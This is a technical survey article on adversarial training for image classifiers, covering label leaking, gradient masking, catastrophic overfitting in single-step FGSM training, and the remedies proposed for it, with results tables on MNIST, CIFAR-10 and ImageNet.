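Weight decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training when a network has several classes or hidden layers. It treats each output as if the attacker could choose a separate worst change for it, while a real attacker has to choose a single change to the image for all outputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy saw this effect on MNIST, where adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit.

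### The 2014 experiment on MNIST

The main test used a maxout network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units to reduce overfitting. Adversarial training lowered its error rate on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They also changed the rule for when to stop training, because the error on clean validation digits had levelled off while the error on attacked ones was still changing. Five runs with different random seeds averaged 0.782% error on clean digits. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error rate of 1.14%. At the time, 0.782% was the best published result for networks not told which pixels are neighbours, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

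Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, the differences were far larger:

| Training | Error rate under FGSM | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise of exactly ±ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise anywhere between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Neither kind of random noise gave real protection. FGSM training cut errors by four fifths, but the network was still highly confident in those that remained.

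In one test, adversarial examples made on the undefended network fooled the defended network 19.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for examples made with the defended network's own gradients. This is unexpected because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The gap was small, and the paper drew no conclusion from it.

### Label leaking

Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio applied the method to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a large network, on batches of 32 pictures, half of them attacked, and gave each attacked picture a weight of 0.3 in the loss. They drew ε at random for each picture, up to 16 levels out of 255, because networks trained with one fixed ε resisted only changes of that size.

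A network trained and tested with FGSM classified attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones. The effect went away when FGSM was replaced with the least-likely-class step, which does not need the true label.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

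Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attribute the network's higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones to label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the pattern it adds carries information about that label. The network learns to use this information, even though the attack doesn't make the picture itself easier to recognise.

In logistic regression, the worst-case perturbation is −yε · sign(w), so every image of one class receives the same pattern and every image of the other class receives its negative. The pattern alone therefore reveals the label. A linear model can't use this information, because the pattern always moves its output toward the wrong class, but a deep network can learn a separate response to the pattern.

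Under the formal criterion, a label has leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it does not. By this test, the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000, at ε = 0.3. Leaking therefore accounts for less than one percentage point of the drop in error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

In testing, the problem can be avoided by computing the FGSM step with the network's predicted label instead of the true one. The same change did not work well in training. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained this way had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, barely above the 36.7% of an undefended network. Training on the least-likely-class step gave 72.2%.

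Removing label leaking still did not make the networks robust. Training on the least-likely-class step raised accuracy under that step from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. But when the attacker repeated the step many times, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

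### Gradient masking

Florian Tramèr and colleagues found a different reason in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Single-step training computes each attack from the network's own gradient, so it can lower the loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can bend sharply around each training picture so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. In the second case the attack becomes weak, but changes that would fool the network still exist.

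This is a form of gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients.

A hint of this appeared in 2014, when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked the hidden layers instead of the pixels. Networks whose hidden units had no upper limit developed activations so large that a change of fixed size no longer mattered.

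To test for masking on ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained Inception v3 in several ways with ε = 16/256. One was the random-start step, then new, which used half the budget for the random move. The gradient steps in the table all target the least likely class, and both networks had a clean error rate of 22.0%.

| Attack | Error rate, undefended | Error rate, adversarially trained |
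|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst attack transferred from other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Attacks transferred from another network did less damage to the undefended network than attacks computed from its own gradient, as expected, but they did more damage to the defended network. Some changes to the input could still fool the defended network, but its own gradient no longer led to them.

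The random step is even stronger evidence because the attack still computes only one gradient. Taking a small random step away from the picture before computing the gradient raised the defended network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack also caused more errors than two full gradient steps, so a random direction was more effective for the first step than the gradient at the picture itself.

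Tramèr and colleagues also measured the masking directly, by comparing the loss after one step with the loss after a strong iterative attack. One step reached 19% of the stronger attack's loss on the undefended network and 7% on the defended one. On MNIST, the defence lowered this ratio from 17% to 0% for one design and from 49% to 16% for another that stayed close to linear. The proportionally smaller drop makes sense because masking depends on sharp bends in the loss surface, and a nearly linear surface has none.

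*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that the masking develops during single-step training. At first, FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts. These amounts later diverge as the loss surface becomes more curved, whereas under PGD training they stay similar throughout. Sometimes the divergence is abrupt, a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting.

It is less clear how much masking depends on the training budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* trained MNIST networks with FGSM and attacked them with ε = 0.3, both directly and through a substitute network. With a training budget of 0.15, the direct attack succeeded 10.1% of the time and the transferred attack 38.5%. With a training budget of 0.3, both succeeded less than 1.5% of the time, which suggested that training on larger changes avoids masking. But Tramèr and colleagues also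 trained with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and still found masking in most of their designs. In one design, FGSM caused errors on 3.7% of digits, while the most effective transferred attack caused errors on 29.3%.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large ε had no robustness to PGD. When ε is smaller, the two attacks often find similar changes to the input, and FGSM is then reasonable to train on.

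Adding a random first step to the training attack did not solve the problem either, at least in this early test. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the random-start attack until it classified more than 90% of such inputs correctly, but its accuracy under PGD-20 was 18.0%.

The pattern in the table has since become a standard warning sign. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several results that should make a tester suspicious:

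- transferred attacks do better than attacks that use the network's own gradients;
- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

They also distinguish gradient masking that a network learns in training, as here, from masking that a designer builds in, for example with an operation that has no gradient.

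### Ensemble adversarial training

If masking arises because the network influences its own attacks, one remedy is to generate the attacks on other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues used several pre-trained networks with fixed weights. The attacks for each batch come from one source chosen at random, either one of these fixed networks or the network in training. The network in training cannot weaken attacks from the fixed networks by bending its own loss surface.

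The method can take less computation per batch than ordinary FGSM training, since engineers can compute the fixed networks' gradients once and store them. But models learn more slowly with it. Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for standard single-step training.

The table gives error rates on ImageNet. "Transferred" means the worst of 20 attacks made on networks that played no part in training.

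| Network and training | Clean | Own one-step attack | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

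Transferred attacks became less effective, and clean accuracy fell slightly. The network's own one-step attack became more effective, partly because training included fewer examples of it and partly because of reduced masking. A single step of it reached 13% or 18% of the strong attack's loss on Inception v3, up from 7%. Adding a third fixed network helped little, so the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network in training rather than from variety among the fixed networks.

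The defence's developers never claimed that it would stop an attacker with full access, so Athalye and colleagues left it out of their tests of defences that claim white-box security. Random-start and iterative attacks caused about as many errors after this training as after standard single-step training, and Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reliably defeats such networks.

The Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, in which attackers had no access to the networks they attacked. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% over all the submitted attacks, on pictures chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the final entries built on it. The eventual winner used a denoising method and also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% under some attacks. The best worst-case accuracy,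 53.6%, came from a team that randomly altered each picture before passing it to the published network.

Better transfer attacks later got past this defence. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that defended networks base their answers on different parts of a picture than ordinary networks do, so an attack tuned to one ordinary network misses the parts that matter to a defended one. They looked instead for a change that works on many slightly shifted copies of the picture, which they found by blurring the gradient before taking its sign. Their best attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average without any access to them. Three of the eight were the ensemble-trained networks in the table above.

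In the 2017 tests, the worst transferred attack caused errors on 34.0%, 33.4% and 27.0% of pictures for those three networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports rates of 89.5%, 90.0% and 82.5% for the same networks, with attacks created using two ordinary networks.

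## Sudden loss of robustness during single-step training

Gradient masking can build up slowly, but in catastrophic overfitting it appears suddenly. A network may gain robustness to PGD for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose almost all of it within a single epoch. In 2020, a simple way to postpone catastrophic overfitting revived interest in single-step training, and researchers have since published many more methods that try to prevent it.

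### Recognising the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above that under FGSM, so FGSM had been nearly as strong as the multi-step attack.

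The name "catastrophic overfitting" is slightly misleading. An ordinarily overfitted network does well on its training pictures and worse on new ones, but in this case accuracy under FGSM rises on test pictures too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore describes the failure as overfitting to the weak attack used in training, and reports the same collapse with a second single-step attack.

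Label leaking refers only to a network inferring the label from the pattern that the attack adds to the picture. Researchers disagree about whether this contributes to the sudden collapse in robustness. Gradient masking is broader than the collapse. Collapsed networks have masked gradients, but so do many others, because masking can also develop gradually or be built in by a designer.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) counts a collapse when PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

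The timing of the collapse depends on the training setup. Accuracy dropped suddenly around epoch 13 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* and after epoch 19 in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021). In the second paper, training on multi-step attacks avoided the problem.

### The random start

FGSM training had a poor reputation when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, compared it with "free" adversarial training. Both methods take full-sized single steps, yet only the free method produced robust networks. One difference is that the free method starts each attack from the previous perturbation instead of from the clean picture. Wong and colleagues guessed that any non-zero starting point would help, and tried a random one:

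δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each pixel

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss at x + δ₀) )

The clip keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean picture | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
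| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy of 46.06% is close to the 45.80% Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD-7, but that older figure comes from a different network and a weaker test. With the same general-purpose speed-ups, PGD-7 scored 4.6 percentage points higher than FGSM with a random start. Those speed-ups also account for most of the time saved. They cut PGD-7 training from about 83 hours to 69 minutes, and replacing PGD with FGSM reduced it to 12 minutes.

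They attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the perturbations. FGSM started from the clean image changes every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so training never includes smaller changes. A step of 16/255 is long enough to carry every pixel to the edge of the budget from any starting point, so it has the same effect, and that version collapsed too. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start in 2017 without success, but with a more restricted starting range and step size.

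### Why the random start fails at larger budgets

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

They also tested whether PGD-10 training works because its perturbations change pixels by varied amounts. They trained networks on PGD-10 but pushed every pixel of the finished perturbation to +ε or −ε, which removed all the smaller changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10 training, so the smaller changes were not needed.

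What the random start does is shorten the attack. Some pixels start on the far side of zero and end up well inside the budget. Averaged over the random starts, the typical change per pixel (the root mean square) is

√( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

For the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε = 8/255. For α = 2ε, it is exactly ε, the same as for plain FGSM, which fits the collapse in the table.

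A shorter perturbation helps because FGSM relies on a linear approximation, whose error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. Cutting the length to 0.89ε removes about a fifth of the error. If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, a plain FGSM step of 7/255 should work just as well. With early stopping, the shorter plain step reached 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% with the random start and well above the 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full 8/255.

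Random starts don't prevent collapse at large perturbation budgets because even 89% of the full step is too long for the linear approximation. Shortening the step further leaves much of the budget out of training. At a budget of 16/255, a random-start network saved before its collapse had 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% after PGD-10 training.

But the length of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation. N-FGSM, a later method by Pau de Jorge and colleagues, adds more noise and omits the clipping. Its typical change per pixel is about 1.5ε, well above that of plain FGSM, yet it trains without collapsing at 16/255. *SORA* raises this objection and argues that varying the size of the perturbation also matters.

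### One collapse, batch by batch

Most studies test robustness once per epoch, which is too seldom to show how a collapse unfolds. To follow one, Pan retrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and ε = 8/255, saving the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs with different random seeds. The table compares two successive checkpoints from one of these runs.

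| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine between the two attacks' directions is 1 if they change the picture in the same way and 0 if the changes are unrelated. By the second checkpoint, the step that the network trained on was unrelated to the changes that would fool it.

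The direction deteriorated before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. In measurements taken every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy then dropped within about 75 batches. None of the once-per-epoch statistics that Pan tried gave a reliable warning.

Clean accuracy rises because, once the training attack stops doing damage, the network is in effect training on ordinary images. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) describes a similar change on MNIST, where the single-step attack could no longer produce harmful perturbations partway through training. After such a change, further training does little to make the network robust again.

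Weak tests miss the collapse. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Even PGD-10 can overestimate robustness. A collapsed network from another of Pan's experiments had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images and 7.5% under AutoAttack.

The collapse did not affect all pictures at once. About 16% of the pictures that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median picture. Beforehand, their median logit margin (the gap between the logit of the right class and the highest logit of any other class) was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others. In a separately trained network, pictures became vulnerable in a similar order.

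### Does the training loss notice?

Alongside the current weights w, Pan kept a running average of them, w̄, updated after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

The averaged network kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan then measured training loss and robustness at points along straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones, with fresh FGSM attacks at each point. On the lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value on every line.

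Pan concludes that the training loss barely changes along this direction. Gradient descent therefore does little to pull the weights back, and the random noise of training can move them away from the robust region.

The 7.5% may make the loss look flatter than it is. The training protocol uses label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right class from 100%. With Pan's setting, the loss on ten classes can't fall below about 1.4, so a small percentage of the total loss can be a much larger share of the part that training can still reduce. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw FGSM accuracy double during a collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a training loss that doesn't improve.

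Pan offers a possible mechanism based on the logit margin. Suppose the last layer changes so that the right class's lead grows on every picture the network already classifies correctly. No prediction changes, so clean accuracy stays the same. But the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits shrinks exponentially. With two classes and a margin m, it is

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

which is 0.12 for a margin of 2, 0.0025 for 6 and 0.00005 for 10. Training therefore exerts almost no force on such a change. (A larger margin also means higher confidence.) According to Pan, the flat loss surface also makes attacks with few steps stall, while longer attacks still reach the decision boundary.

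The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a very small gradient works as well as a large one unless it rounds to zero. Wider margins alone also don't explain why the attack's direction became unrelated to PGD's, which requires the loss surface to bend as well as flatten. Pan calls the construction a sketch and does not claim to have proved that it occurs in full-sized networks.

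### Why the loss surface bends

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the collapse by local nonlinearity. They measure it by comparing the input gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓ loss(x), ∇ₓ loss(x + η) )

If the loss is linear within the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst possible change. In the experiment, the alignment dropped sharply when the collapse occurred. The effect does not require a deep network, since a single convolutional filter could make the loss highly nonlinear.

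The order of events supports the explanation that robustness collapses because the loss surface becomes nonlinear. *SORA* describes an FGSM run in which gradient alignment started to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. But any such collapse requires some nonlinearity, because PGD can't do better than FGSM on a perfectly linear surface. The explanation correctly identifies what changes, but leaves open why training makes the surface nonlinear.

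Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee located the distortion more precisely. In a paper from 2020, they showed that it lies along the direction of the single-step attack. *SORA* has striking figures for this effect, from networks trained with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and tested at other budgets:

| Test budget | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | SORA-trained network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
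| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 69.41% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 63.95% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 51.78% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 32.92% |

A step of 3/255 damages the collapsed network far more than a step of 5/255. The network misclassifies images in a region between the clean image and the one produced by the training attack. FGSM with the training budget steps past this region, while PGD reaches it. *SORA* calls this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has learned to resist particular step sizes.

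This account explains why a large, fixed step is dangerous. It also suggests a remedy, which Kim and colleagues tried. They divided the FGSM step into several equal parts, tested the network after each part, and trained on the point that did the most damage. The extra tests slow training.

Neither account explains how such a strange boundary benefits the network. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They induced the collapse by adding features to natural images that help a network tell the classes apart but are not enough to make it robust. On this view, the network uses an easy but fragile pattern as a shortcut, and the single-step attack fails to disrupt that pattern.

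This is unusually good evidence because it comes from manipulating a possible cause rather than observing what accompanies the collapse. But it shows only that such features can trigger the failure, not that they cause every collapse on unmodified CIFAR-10. The data also matter in other ways. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), a single-step method with a perturbation budget of 12/255 and enlarged steps collapsed when trained on the images with the largest gradients, but not when trained on those with the smallest.

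In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone plants a small pattern, the trigger, in some training pictures, and the network learns to associate it with a class. They propose that FGSM's perturbations contain weak triggers of this kind, and that the network then develops one pathway for the contents of the picture and another for the trigger.

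Their main test adds a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average perturbation for its class, so that the perturbations share less of a pattern. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the random-start method ended with a PGD-10 accuracy of 0.00% without the penalty, compared with 33.99% and no collapse when the penalty was added.

Their accuracy figures give the idea less support. If FGSM's pattern revealed the label, a collapsed network should do better on attacked pictures than on pictures with random noise, which reveals nothing. These are the results for two ResNet-18 networks after random-start training at 16/255:

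| Test pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.80% | 39.40% |
| With the random starting noise only | 83.16% | 52.36% |
| Under FGSM | 76.62% | 47.41% |
| Under PGD-10 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In both cases accuracy is lower under FGSM than with noise alone. On CIFAR-100 the network is more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, which looks like label leaking, but noise alone raises accuracy even more. Zhao and colleagues describe the trigger as weak and report that accuracy on training pictures is at least as high with the attack as without it. However, familiarity with noisy pictures explains part of what a trigger would explain.

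Weight drift instead explains why training doesn't correct the problem once it starts. This explanation also has a gap. Pan's mathematical argument assumes that the drift is random, with no preferred direction, but Pan also found that under plain FGSM training the drift is biased and eventually shifts the running average too. The shortcut and trigger accounts are attempts to explain what causes this bias.

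The explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to. The evidence is strongest for the claim that a region of misclassified inputs forms along the attack direction and the single step then jumps over it. This also explains why robustness is lost suddenly, since training provides less robustness as the attack weakens, and the boundary can then distort further. There is much weaker evidence for any single original cause. Penalties based on very different theories all prevent the collapse in some settings, so a penalty's success does not show that its theory is correct.

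### Noise and better starting points

N-FGSM is the simplest remedy that works at large budgets. It draws noise from twice the usual range, takes a full FGSM step from there and does not clip the result to the budget:

x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss at x + η), with each ηᵢ between −2ε and 2ε

N-FGSM generates training examples at many different distances from the clean image, so resisting attacks at only one distance is not enough. In *SORA*'s tests on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM did not suddenly lose robustness at 4, 8, 12 or 16/255. However, its stronger perturbations reduce clean accuracy, which was only 61.20% at 16/255.

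N-FGSM is not reliable on all data. On PathMNIST, a collection of small microscope images of tissue in nine classes, it reached only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Halving the step size raised PGD-10 accuracy on this dataset from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

FGSM-PGI replaces the random start with a more informed one. It stores the perturbation for each picture and uses it as the starting point in a later epoch, so the attack gains strength over many epochs, much as PGD does over many steps. FGSM-MEP, which Zhao and colleagues tested, builds the starting point δ₀ from a running average of earlier perturbations. It also adds a penalty if the logits f change between the start and the end of the step:

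β · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀)‖²

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared about twenty single-step methods under the same conditions, and FGSM-PGI gave consistent results at 8/255. FGSM-MEP collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255.

LIET, from 2025, addresses label leaking by removing label information during training so that the network can't exploit it. Pan and Yao measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 49.99% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three runs.

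### Penalties for uneven gradients and changing logits

GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises a lack of gradient alignment directly:

loss(x + δ) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ loss(x), ∇ₓ loss(x + η) ) ]

A penalty that aligns the input gradients keeps the loss nearly linear within the perturbation budget, so FGSM stays close to the worst-case attack. Because the penalty contains gradients, updating the weights requires differentiating through them, which makes training much slower.

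Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the collapse at all the budgets they tested on CIFAR-10, up to 16/255. Zhao and colleagues found that robustness still collapsed with GradAlign at 16/255 in all three runs. The two experiments used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement. On PathMNIST at 8/255, *SORA* reports PGD-10 accuracy of at most 8.65% across five values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0.

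Preventing the sudden loss of robustness may not require alignment. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first aligned the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then removed the alignment and kept only the noise added to the image, and this still worked. The simplified method closely resembles a random start, except that the noise becomes part of the image and does not count towards the perturbation.

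NuAT belongs to a family of methods that penalise changes in the network's output, known as consistency penalties. For each batch it arranges the logits in a table with one row per picture and one column per class, once for the clean pictures (Z) and once for the attacked ones (Z′). It then minimises

loss(x) + λ · ‖Z′ − Z‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The penalty is zero only if the attack changes no logit in the batch. Computing it for the whole batch means that the pictures influence one another, unlike in a penalty that treats each picture separately.

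*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* gives a reason why such penalties make sense. If Δz is the change in a picture's logits under attack, and g is the slope of the clean loss with respect to the logits, then

loss(x + δ) ≤ loss(x) + g · Δz + ¼ ‖Δz‖²

If a network classifies a clean picture well and its logits barely change when the picture is attacked, its loss on the attacked picture must also be low. This holds only for the perturbation that the single step finds, so the network may still misclassify the picture under other perturbations.

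NuAT stayed stable at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs, with a final PGD-10 accuracy of 34.85%. It did badly on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. In Pan and Yao's comparison at 8/255, its AutoAttack accuracy there was 14.41%, compared with 26.64% for LIET. Pan found that the penalty was too large. In a related method, lowering its coefficient from 4 to 1.25 and adjusting a second penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.20% to 27.15%.

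### Choosing the step size from the curvature

*SORA* tries to stop the attack from jumping over the pocket. Along the FGSM direction p, which is +1 or −1 for each pixel, it approximates the loss by a parabola:

loss(x + αp) ≈ loss(x) + α ‖g‖₁ + ½ α² pᵀHp

Here g is the input gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute entries, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the parabola bends downwards, its highest point is at α = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H directly would be far too slow. But training already computes a second gradient when it updates the weights on the attacked picture, and extending that calculation back to the pixels gives the input gradient there, g′, at almost no extra cost. The change from g to g′ reveals the curvature. In practice the rule is

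α* = min( 2ε, 0.02 / (1 − r) ), where r is a running average of pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

If the surface is linear, r is 1 and the step is at its maximum of 2ε. For r = 0.5 the step is about 10/255, and for r = 0 it is about 5/255. *SORA* applies the estimate to the next batch, assuming the surface changes little between batches. It then gives every pixel value its own random step between 0 and α* and, like N-FGSM, does not clip the result to the budget.

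The cosine between the two gradients, which the paper calls PertAlign, also serves as a warning signal because it drops towards zero as a collapse begins. It reacts about as early as gradient alignment but needs no additional pass through the network.

On CIFAR-10, *SORA* avoided the collapse at all four budgets:

| Training budget | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, PGD-10 | SORA, clean | SORA, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
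| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 87.85% | 66.86% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 72.18% | 37.32% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 67.66% | 27.12% |

The method is no more robust than N-FGSM here, but it keeps more clean accuracy at the larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the budget for which the paper tracks the curvature estimate, the rule chose the maximum step almost all the time. The estimate therefore can't explain the method's success at that budget, and the random step sizes are the likely reason.

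On PathMNIST, *SORA* reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The estimate matters there, since removing the adaptive step size lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. However, two of the method's three settings were also chosen using PathMNIST, so it isn't an independent test. ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, is a fairer test. *SORA*'s lead over N-FGSM was smaller there, with 18.56% accuracy against 15.52% under AutoAttack, while plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.00%.

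### Acting on the weights

Zhao and colleagues noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights that are far larger than the rest of their layer. They penalise these outliers by adding up, over all the convolutional weights,

exp( |w − w̄| / w̄ − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

where w̄ is the average absolute weight in the layer. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The exponential makes the penalty negligible for most weights and severe for any that differ from the average by much more than ten times its value. With the random-start method at 16/255, all three runs remained stable and ended with a PGD-10 accuracy of 36.21%. Ordinary weight decay did not prevent the collapse.

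They also tried a standard method for removing backdoors, training the collapsed network on clean images for one epoch. This restored stable training, but the collapse tended to return.

Pan's remedy is to go back to the running average. After each epoch, the method compares the current PGD-10 accuracy on validation pictures with the best so far. If it has dropped by more than 8 points, the averaged weights replace the current ones:

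w ← w̄

Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and no more than five are allowed. Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs, in which accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points during healthy training but always dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of a collapse. The reset must happen quickly. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average itself had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

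The method fails on plain FGSM training because the average drifts along with the weights. Pan therefore combines it with two consistency penalties. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this combination collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of the four runs with resets, where AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%.

The four protected runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because only one of them needed a reset. Another used a seed that had collapsed without protection, but this time it stayed healthy without a reset, so the method can't have saved it. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The seed that did need resets is better evidence, because a single reset at a fixed epoch rescued it too.

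### Which remedies hold at which budgets

The table summarises the results on CIFAR-10. A dash marks a budget at which the experiments described here did not test the remedy.

| Remedy | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Usually works | Collapsed in 3 of 3 runs |
| N-FGSM | No collapse | No collapse |
| Prior-guided start | Consistent results (FGSM-PGI) | Collapsed in 3 of 3 runs (FGSM-MEP) |
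| LIET | Consistent results | – |
| GradAlign | No collapse | No collapse in one study, 3 of 3 runs in another |
| NuAT | Consistent results | No collapse in 3 runs |
| SORA | No collapse | No collapse |
| Weight-outlier penalty | – | No collapse in 3 runs |
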